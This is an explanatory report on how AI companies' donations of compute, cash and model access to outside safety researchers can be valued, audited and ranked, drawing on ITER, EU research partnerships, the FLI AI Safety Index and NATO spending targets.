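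Anthropic acknowledges that the slowest part is now the human work of checking, reporting and fixing flaws, and that some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly. Credits for finding more flaws are of limited use to a volunteer who already can't keep up with the reports, although credits can also help with writing fixes. A dollar of the $4 million in cash may well have been worth more to the maintainers than a dollar of the $100 million in credits.

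### Cost to the giver and benefit to others

Anthropic's gains don't make a repaired program less secure, and a surplus vaccine protects a patient as well as one that a government bought specially. The Center for Global Development's *Should Donated COVID-19 Vaccines Count as ODA?* says the benefits of wider vaccination dwarf the cost, but answers the question in its title with "that depends". Kenny's *Official Development Assistance, Global Public Goods, and Implications for Climate Finance* similarly separates whether spending is aid from whether it provides a global public good and whether it uses money efficiently.

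Suppose one company gives researchers idle computing that costs it $1 million to supply and is worth $5 million to them. Another gives $5 million in cash, as it does every year, but this time announces it as a new commitment. A funder planning next year's research can treat the two gifts as equal, because each is worth $5 million to researchers. A government that wants companies to share the burden fairly should give the second company five times as much credit. But anyone who wants to know what the commitments changed should credit only the first company, since the second would have given the money anyway.

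If the first company's gift also brings in $2 million of profit from new customers, the company gains $1 million overall and has made no sacrifice, but the researchers still have computing worth $5 million to them.

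## How can a claimed contribution be checked?

A company that donates computing writes the announcement and often keeps the usage logs, so most of the evidence about the donation comes from the company itself. To check the donation, an outsider needs a dated pledge, a record of delivery, a record of use and a public output.

### Four records

The pledge is the easiest to find, but companies can edit their web pages, so the checker should save a copy the same day. The pledge needs an amount, a unit and a period. If the amount is a percentage, it also needs a base that outsiders can quantify, which OpenAI's 20 percent pledge lacked. A pledge of "up to" an amount is also a problem because it sets no minimum.

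The giver has records of which accounts it credited, and the recipient has records of whether the credits arrived and worked. The giver's records may overstate delivery if they count credits as delivered once a code has been emailed, because the recipient may never redeem it. Recipients' reports may also be unreliable, since a lab that hopes for another grant next year has a reason not to complain. It helps to ask every recipient and compare the total with the giver's figure. Suppose a company reports delivering 1 million chip-hours to ten labs, but the labs confirm only 850,000. Some accounts may never have been opened, or the labs may be counting a different 12 months, so the checker can ask about both.

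The provider's billing system records use, and recipients can usually download their own bills. But a bill for rented chips shows how long they were reserved, even if they did nothing useful. For example, a lab that leaves eight idle chips running over a 48-hour weekend is billed for 384 chip-hours.

Anyone can confirm that a published test or paper exists, and the acknowledgements often name who paid for it. But one paper may thank three donors, and each can list it as a result of its own gift. If the authors withhold a result for security reasons, someone who has seen it, such as a government testing body, can at least confirm that it exists.

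### Credit values in the ITER project

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. Its seven members are the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. They supply most of it as finished parts, and the same part can cost much more to make in one country than in another. The members therefore agreed on the value of each part in advance. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006) contains the rules they negotiated, including draft regulations for contributions in kind:

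1. The members put the total value of construction at 3,577.7 thousand ITER Units of Account. The ITER Organization, which runs the project, calls the unit an "in-house currency". One unit equals $1,000 at January 1989 prices.
2. They divided the total. The EU, as host, took 45.46 percent and each of the others took 9.09 percent.
3. They split the hardware into about 90 packages and gave each one a value and one or more suppliers. The United States took on the central solenoid, a large magnet, for 39,600 units.
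4. Before work starts on a package, the member's national agency signs an agreement with the ITER Organization. It sets the credit value, the specifications, the delivery dates and the conditions for accepting the part.
5. The agency then hires a manufacturer, and ITER staff monitor the work. The member earns credit as the work passes agreed milestones, and ownership normally moves to the ITER Organization when it accepts the part.

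A member that can't deliver has to agree on a recovery plan or pay the ITER Organization enough to have the part made, including administrative costs. Members can also lend staff. The draft rules base the value of a lent employee on what the ITER Organization pays its own staff in comparable jobs, plus other direct costs. This method would suit AI companies well, because a month of an engineer's time would earn similar credit whether the engineer's salary was $200,000 or $2 million.

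Fixed credits stop a member from claiming more because its factories are expensive. They also protect the shares from changes in exchange rates, an advantage that Fusion for Energy, the EU's agency for the project, mentions in *What is the European contribution to ITER?* The same approach would work for ordinary computing. Two companies that each delivered 100,000 hours on H100 chips would earn the same credit, even if one charged its customers $3 an hour and the other $6.

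However, the credits don't show what anyone spent. *ITER Status of In-Kind Procurement* (2015), a workshop presentation, says that members don't report their actual costs, which may be several times the credit value. It put one unit at about €1,700 in 2014 prices, which makes the EU's original share of construction worth about €2.8 billion. By the end of 2024, Fusion for Energy expected its obligations to ITER to cost €25.8 billion in 2024 prices, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Annual report on EU joint undertakings for the 2024 financial year* (2025). The two figures don't cover exactly the same things, but inflation can explain only a small part of the gap. A similar system for AI companies would show who had delivered their share of the work, but little about how much each had sacrificed.

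It would also be hard to set up. The ITER negotiations lasted from November 2001 to April 2006, partly because of a dispute over the site, even though the members already had a detailed engineering design to price. Shared safety work has no such design. Companies could probably agree on a credit for an H100-hour, but a month of access to an unreleased model would be much harder to value. The values would also need regular updates. The ITER Organization adjusts its published figures every year for refinements and changes to the project.

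Representatives of every ITER member sit on the board that audits ITER's accounts, according to the ITER Organization's *2020 Financial Report* (2021). AI companies might not want their rivals to see their computing records, so they would probably need an outside auditor.

### In-kind contributions to Europe's Joint Undertakings

The EU also funds eleven research partnerships called Joint Undertakings, most of them with industry, in fields such as aviation, hydrogen and computer chips. The EU pays in cash and companies contribute largely in kind. Unlike ITER, these partnerships value a contribution by what it cost, so somebody has to check the costs.

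A company's in-kind contribution is its eligible costs on a joint project minus any money it received for them from the partnership, participating governments or other EU programmes. For example, if a company has €10 million in eligible costs and gets €6 million from the partnership and €1 million from another EU programme, its contribution is €3 million. The contribution enters the partnership's accounts only after certification and validation. An outside firm then audits the accounts, and the Court of Auditors reviews the firm's work before giving its own opinion.

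Companies can also count "additional activities", a second category that is easier to satisfy. These activities are outside the partnership's work programme but support its general aims. Science|Business' *Joint undertakings have mixed success securing private resources* gives studies and investments in labs as examples. Their costs also need certification and validation, but the Court of Auditors doesn't audit them because they appear only in the notes to the accounts. The Court warns that some additional activities may do less for a partnership's goals because they don't go through the same competitive selection.

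For 2024, the Court of Auditors gave clean opinions on the accounts and payments of all eleven partnerships and Fusion for Energy. But it found mistakes when it traced 33 of the partnerships' payments to the organisations that received them. Some had miscalculated hourly staff rates, reported subcontractors as staff or claimed for ineligible equipment. These were claims for grants, but in-kind claims are based on the same kind of cost records and probably contain similar mistakes.

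By the end of 2024, the partnerships from the EU's previous budget period had reached 96 percent of their combined contribution targets. Members other than the EU had contributed about €11.8 billion, of which about €5 billion (43 percent) was for additional activities. In the hydrogen partnership, contributions for these activities totaled €1,039 million against a target of €285 million, which lifted the partnership to 176 percent of its overall target.

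The supercomputing partnership, EuroHPC, had the opposite problem. Its private members had contributed about €19.8 million, against a minimum target of €420 million, partly because they can earn in-kind credit only on innovation grants, which make up about 30 percent of EuroHPC's grant activity. By the end of 2024, EuroHPC had reached 0.3 percent of its €900 million target for 2021 to 2027.

The hydrogen companies may not have exaggerated, but a broad category with lighter checks makes it easier for a company to count a laboratory it would have built anyway. An AI company would have the same opportunity if it could count "related safety activities" towards a pledge.

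In October 2026, Capital's *Cercetarea UE, sub lupa auditorilor*, a Romanian news report, reported that the audit for 2025 found private contributions still far below the expected level at several partnerships. The auditors also gave a qualified opinion on the payments of one partnership, Global Health EDCTP3, because they found errors in most of the transactions they examined.

The cost method prevents a company from counting public money as its own or valuing its work at a price it chose itself, but it is slow. At the end of 2024, about €1.5 billion of members' reported contributions to the older partnerships still awaited validation. Administration took up only about 4 percent of the research partnerships' payment budgets that year, but that figure excludes the companies' own bookkeeping. AI companies would also have to show someone how much it costs them to supply computing, which they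 may consider a trade secret. An auditor could inspect the costs privately and publish only the total.

### Rules for counting compute

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven rules for counting cost and compute under laws that apply only to models above a certain cost or amount of compute. Some of the rules need adapting for contributions, because a developer facing such a threshold wants a low count, whereas a company announcing a contribution wants a high one.

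The first is to count everything a developer uses to make a model, including failed attempts. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop, but left out the cost of training R1, another model it had used to teach V3. The Frontier Model Forum's guidelines would let developers leave out discarded versions, which the paper describes as a loophole. For a gift, the equivalent is to count all the computing the recipients use, including for abandoned experiments, because research needs them. The giver shouldn't add a share of what it spent on training the model, since it would have spent that money anyway.

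The second rule excludes open resources that a developer got free from others. A company that runs somebody else's open model for researchers could claim the cost of running it but not the cost of training it. The paper suggests an exception for resources that the developer itself released shortly before a project, say within six months. This would keep the developer from hiding part of the work by publishing it first.

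Developers may also exclude work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society, if they can justify this to an auditor. In a record of safety contributions, the same justification would be a reason to include the work, and developers would still have an incentive to define this category too broadly.

The most useful rule for gifts is that developers should itemise their reports and give reasons for each estimate and exclusion. Estimates are sometimes unavoidable, because a lab that uses credits for a closed model can report its tokens and its bill but can't see how much computing each answer took. The paper also recommends separate thresholds for cost and compute, because a project can be expensive but use little compute, or the reverse. A record of a gift should likewise give both dollars and physical units.

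### What a cloud provider can see

A cloud provider knows which customer rented which chips, when and for how long. It can usually measure how much power the chips drew and how much data moved in and out. This information often lets it guess the type of work. For example, thousands of linked chips running steadily for weeks are probably training a large model.

Usage logs are good evidence of how much a customer used but poor evidence of what it was for. Providers don't normally read their customers' code or data, and some customers use encryption that prevents it. Even a provider that could read everything might struggle to tell safety research from product development, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests looks much like any other fine-tuning. A company that offers its own model over the internet is in a better position, since the questions and answers pass through its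 servers, although its contracts may limit what it can keep or read.

Checking a contribution's purpose usually requires inside access. Anthropic itself measured the share of its research compute that goes to safety, which it puts at 6 percent. The METR employees who now have access to Anthropic's internal systems could check this figure by relabelling a random sample of jobs and comparing the results, if their access includes the job logs. METR's October and November reviews don't settle whether the figure is accurate, because they covered sections of Anthropic's August risk report, which came out before the compute figures.

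Companies can allow such a check without publishing all the underlying data. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, which proposes ways to track how much AI research is done by AI, suggests that companies could share the most sensitive measures only with selected parties, such as governments and outside auditors. *When AI Builds AI*, by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes some early transparency laws but says that information about this automation currently depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

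California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new frontier model for catastrophic risks. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for independent outside evaluations of the most advanced models, with some exceptions. These disclosures could help confirm a claim about evaluation access, but they are much less useful for checking a gift of credits, because both sets of rules are about the risks of a developer's own models.

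### A sample record

The record below is an invented example for a gift of computing credits. It has a third column because one verifier can rarely confirm everything.

| Item | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Giver | Company C | Announcement of 11 January 2027, with a saved copy |
| Recipient | A university research group | Signed grant agreement |
| Units | Credits for 200,000 H100-hours, delivered on 1 March 2027 | Confirmed by both sides |
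| Price basis | List price of $3 an hour on the delivery date, or $600,000; cost to the giver not disclosed | Published price list |
| Period | 12 months from delivery | Grant agreement |
| Restrictions | Approved safety projects only; Company C's platform only; no transfer or resale | Grant agreement |
| Amount used | 130,000 H100-hours, or $390,000 at the same price; the rest expired | Company C's logs, matched with the group's bills |
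| Outputs | One safety test, published with its code; a second paper is unfinished and not counted | Public web page |
| Other claims | Company C also counts the gift towards a $10 million pledge from 2026 | Company C's annual report |
| Verifier | An accountant paid by neither side, who checked delivery and use but not whether the work was safety research | Signed statement |

Any total of Company C's contributions should count this gift as part of the $10 million pledge, not in addition to it. Nobody outside the company knows what the computing cost to supply. Nobody has checked what the jobs were for either, though a specialist could do so by reading a sample of the group's code.

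If the accountant charges $5,000, the check costs less than 1 percent of the announced value. For a $50,000 grant, it would cost 10 percent, which is hard to justify. A fund with hundreds of small grants could instead check a random sample, as the Court of Auditors does with payments.

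## Can developers be ranked by what they contribute?

An assessor can rank developers on any one kind of contribution, such as cash given to outside researchers. To rank them overall, the assessor also has to decide how much each kind matters, and a different decision can reverse the order.

Public scorecards mostly grade AI companies on how safely they run their own business. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) mostly does this too, but one of its 37 indicators covers support for outside safety research. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the Index twice a year to create what it calls "reputational pressure" on companies.

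### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The July 2026 edition covers nine companies. The institute's staff collected public documents, news reports and answers to a 35-question survey until 3 June, then sorted the evidence into six domains, including risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts volunteered to grade it. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford.

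The experts give each company a letter grade in the domains that match their expertise. The institute converts the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averages the experts' grades in each domain, and averages the six domain scores. The experts use their own judgement to weigh the indicators within each domain, so outsiders can't tell how much a research grant affected a grade. They also can't see how much the experts disagreed, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

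Small differences in score can change a letter grade. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, 0.04 short of a B-. OpenAI got 2.28, a C, 0.02 short of the C+ it had in the previous edition. Assuming five experts graded each domain, raising two of OpenAI's 30 grades by one step could have been enough to keep its C+.

### What counts as support for outside research

The indicator on outside research covers mentoring, funding and deep access to models. It belongs to the Existential Safety domain, which is about preparing for extreme risks from future AI. The institute doesn't publish a separate grade for this indicator, so the table shows each company's grade for the whole domain.

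| Company | Overall grade | Existential Safety | Funding recorded | Model access recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | D+ | Credits, usually $1,000 each; funded fellowships | Deeper access for a few testing partners |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | D+ | $7.5 million to The Alignment Project; credits of up to $1,000 each | Deep access for trusted outside assessors |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | D | A fund of $5–15 million a year, which may not exist | Possible access for the fund's grantees |
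| Meta | D+ (1.32) | F | None found | Versions of its Muse Spark model for evaluators before release |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | None found | Open weights |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | None found | Open weights |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | None found | None found |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | None found | Open weights and intermediate checkpoints |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | None found | Open weights |

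Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also provide mentors for MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. The institute found no formal mentoring programme at the other six companies.

The indicator probably has little effect on the overall grade. If the experts weighted the domain's four indicators equally, it would make up one twenty-fourth of the total. Going from an F to an A on it would then add only 0.17 points to xAI's overall score, although that would be enough to raise its overall grade to a D-.

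The evidence for the indicator has gaps. It omits the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI support. It also includes the Google DeepMind fund, the largest sum in the table, based on a third-party website. Granted AI, a directory of grants, removed its own entry for that fund because it couldn't confirm it against an official source, though it noted the fund may exist under another name. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) confirms a joint funding call of up to $10 million with Schmidt Sciences and other partners, but the company announced it on 11 June, eight days after the institute stopped collecting evidence.

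### What $1,000 of credits can buy

The researcher-credit programmes are small. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 per researcher and especially wants to help early-career researchers with little funding. Anthropic gives credits for safety and alignment topics it considers "high priority", according to its *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026). The institute reports that Anthropic occasionally gives more than the usual $1,000.

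At an assumed price of $25 per million output tokens, and ignoring the cost of input, $1,000 in credits buys 40 million tokens. That is enough for 20,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each, which would cover a student's study of how a chatbot responds to dangerous questions. But a researcher testing an AI agent that uses 2 million tokens per task would get only 20 runs from the same credits. Even if all 20 succeeded, the agent's true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 14 percent.

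Anthropic has offered other scientists up to $20,000 in credits per project, 20 times the usual safety award, according to UBC's *Anthropic’s AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025). This doesn't show that Anthropic spends more on science than on safety, because the total depends on how many awards it makes. The Index doesn't record that number for the safety credits either. OpenAI would have to make 7,500 awards of $1,000 to match its grant to The Alignment Project.

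### Open weights as a contribution

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and study them. The institute calls this "de facto deep access", and in some ways it is better than anything a closed developer offers. Researchers can examine the model's internals, fine-tune it, run as many queries as they can afford, and publish without the company's permission. DeepSeek also releases intermediate checkpoints, which let researchers study how a behaviour developed.

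Open weights don't include the training data or any help from the company's staff. Outsiders usually get the weights only on release, too late for their findings to stop it. Researchers also have to pay for computing. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, that costs $39 an hour, so a $1,000 grant would last about a day.

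A company that publishes weights to attract customers would probably have done so without any safety commitment, so the release may not be an additional contribution to safety. Releasing weights can also do harm, because users can remove the safeguards and the company can't take the weights back. The institute has a separate indicator for whether companies stop users from fine-tuning away a model's safeguards, which is very hard to do with open weights. The same release can raise a company's score on one indicator and lower it on another.

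The Future of Life Institute hasn't treated open weights consistently. Its Summer 2025 edition separated frontier models from less advanced ones and listed Google's Gemma 3 and xAI's Grok-1 among the less advanced. The 2026 evidence drops the distinction, mentions neither model, and reports no deep access at xAI. The earlier approach was better, since a finding about an old or weak model may not apply to the newest ones. A record of open weights should state the release date, the licence, and how the model compared with the best available at the time.

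After coming last in the Index, Mistral told AFP that the framework isn't suited to its way of developing AI models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection is fair for the safeguards indicator. But Mistral also has no published safety framework and didn't answer the institute's survey, and it could have done both while developing open models. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and xAI didn't answer the survey either.

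### Other scorecards

The nonprofit SaferAI rates companies' published safety frameworks, and the institute borrows SaferAI's indicators for one domain. AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, is more relevant here because it tracks how companies help safety research, but he last updated it in September 2025.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the index's average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The index added indicators and companies in 2025, which may explain part of the fall. Scores for contributions would also be hard to compare between editions if the categories changed.

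### Totals or shares

Suppose company A has $60 billion in revenue and gives $60 million in computing credits, while company B has $5 billion in revenue and gives $10 million in cash. A gives six times as much as B, but only 0.1 percent of its revenue, compared with 0.2 percent for B.

The total is the better measure for a funder who wants to know how much research the gifts can support. The share is fairer for judging effort, because a small company could never lead a ranking by totals. A's total would be only three times B's if researchers valued the credits at half their list price.

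Like a share of compute, a share of revenue can change even when the contribution doesn't. If B's revenue triples and it still gives $10 million, its share falls to about 0.07 percent, below A's. Profit doesn't work as a base for a company that makes a loss, and few companies publish enough about their compute to make it a usable base.

### How the weights decide the winner

Suppose A lets 20 outside groups query an unreleased model, while B gives two groups access to its model's internals. A scorer awards 10 points to the leader on each of total giving, share of revenue and number of groups, and awards the other company points in proportion. For depth of access, the scorer awards A 2 points and B 8.

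| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Total given | 10 | 1.7 |
| Share of revenue | 5 | 10 |
| Number of groups with access | 10 | 1 |
| Depth of access | 2 | 8 |
| Score with equal weights | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Score with 40% each for share and depth, 10% each for the rest | 4.8 | 7.5 |

The order depends on the weights, as it does with scores for access alone. If the two measures in each pair have equal weight, B ranks above A when share and depth together have more than about 61 percent of the total. Evidence about the companies can't settle whether that is too much, because the answer depends on what the scorer values.

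The order can also change when another company enters. Company C has $400 billion in revenue, gives $600 million, and offers access to fewer than 20 groups. The scorer measures total giving against the leader, so A's score for total giving drops from 10 to 1. With equal weights, A now gets 4.5 and B gets 4.8, so B moves ahead even though neither has changed anything. Fixed standards avoid this problem. The institute's experts grade against written descriptions of what earns each letter grade, so a new company doesn't automatically change the others' grades.

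### NATO's version of the problem

NATO has long debated how to compare allies that contribute in different ways. Its officials often describe the contributions as "cash, capabilities and contributions", meaning what a country spends on defence, what forces and equipment it has, and what it sends on operations. In 2014 the allies agreed to aim to spend 2 percent of GDP on defence within a decade, and a fifth of that on major equipment. In 2025 they set a new target of 5 percent by 2035, of which up to 1.5 percentage points can go to related areas such as infrastructure.

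The main criticism of these targets is that they measure what a country spends rather than what its allies can rely on. Greece spent more than 2 percent of GDP throughout the 2010s, but most of the money went on personnel, including pensions. Denmark spent well under 2 percent, yet it fought in some of the most dangerous parts of Afghanistan and had one of the coalition's highest death rates relative to population. A recession can also help a country reach the target. A country that spends 1.8 percent of GDP on defence will reach 2 percent if its GDP shrinks by 10 percent and its defence budget stays the same.

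Supporters can reply that a simple target is easy to understand and hard to evade. In 2014, three NATO allies met the alliance's target of spending 2 percent of GDP on defense, and more than 20 did in 2024. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 explains much of the increase, but the target gave governments a figure to aim for.

AI companies would be harder to compare than NATO members, which share a definition of defence spending. Spending gets most of the attention in NATO, partly because the alliance publishes each country's figure but keeps most of its capability targets secret. A ranking of AI companies could easily focus on the dollar value of their credits for a similar reason, since companies announce that value but often keep the terms of evaluation access private.

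### What a ranking encourages

A company that wants a higher rank will do whatever raises its score with the least effort. For example, the institute counts technical safety papers, and credits Anthropic with 46 since 2023, Google DeepMind with 40 and OpenAI with 28. A company could raise its count by publishing one study as three papers. The institute also scores companies on whether they answer its survey, and answering requires no safety research.

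Developers can also raise their rank cheaply by giving away credits. xAI could fill its empty funding entry with 100 awards of $1,000 in credits. Assuming credits cost 30 percent of their list price to supply, the awards would cost xAI about $30,000. A private warning to other developers about a dangerous weakness could do far more good, but the institute might never hear of it. If the same staff handle credits and warnings, a ranking gives them a reason to spend their time on credits.

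Some evidence suggests that companies respond to the Index. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reported that five leading companies had taken part in the survey for the first time. But answering a survey takes little effort, and xAI stopped responding in the next edition. Between those two editions, four companies' overall grades fell and only one rose. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) similarly described the largest companies as weakening key commitments. The grade comparison is imperfect because the institute added two indicators and a new expert, and the grades might have fallen further without the Index. Still, the pressure hasn't been strong enough to produce a general improvement.

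### Three ways to report

The case for a single score is that people will read it. Journalists can put it in a headline, and a company can't hide a poor result by advertising its best one. But journalists can misreport even a simple ranking. NDTV's report put DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, the reverse of their actual positions. A company also learns very little from a single score about what to improve.

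A profile lists each kind of contribution on its own line, in its own unit. A's would read "$60 million of credits at list price, 0.1 percent of revenue, 20 groups, queries only", and B's would read "$10 million in cash, 0.2 percent of revenue, two groups, access to internals". A researcher who needs computing and a government worried about hidden goals could each find the relevant line. However, a company can choose to quote only its best line, and the entries need to rest on comparable evidence. When the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) asked who had tested each company's best model and for which risks, Anthropic answered with links to its published documents, leaving the institute to find the details.

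Minimum standards require every company to reach a set level for each kind of contribution. Suppose the minimums are 0.1 percent of revenue, five groups with access to unreleased models, and access to internals for at least one of those groups. A fails because it gives no group access to internals, and B fails because it gives access to too few groups. Neither can make up for the failure by giving more money, which is the main advantage over a single score. But somebody has to choose the levels, and companies may stop once they reach them. Giving five groups access may also be a heavy burden for a small developer.

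A profile with a few minimum standards for access would probably work best. Researchers can't use credits to buy access that a company refuses to sell, so a large gift of computing shouldn't offset a refusal to let anyone examine the model. Gifts of money and computing are easier to compare, and the profile could report them in full without setting a minimum. A publisher that also wants a single score should show how the order changes under different weights. For A and B, it would report that A leads unless share and depth together make up more than about 61 percent of the weight.
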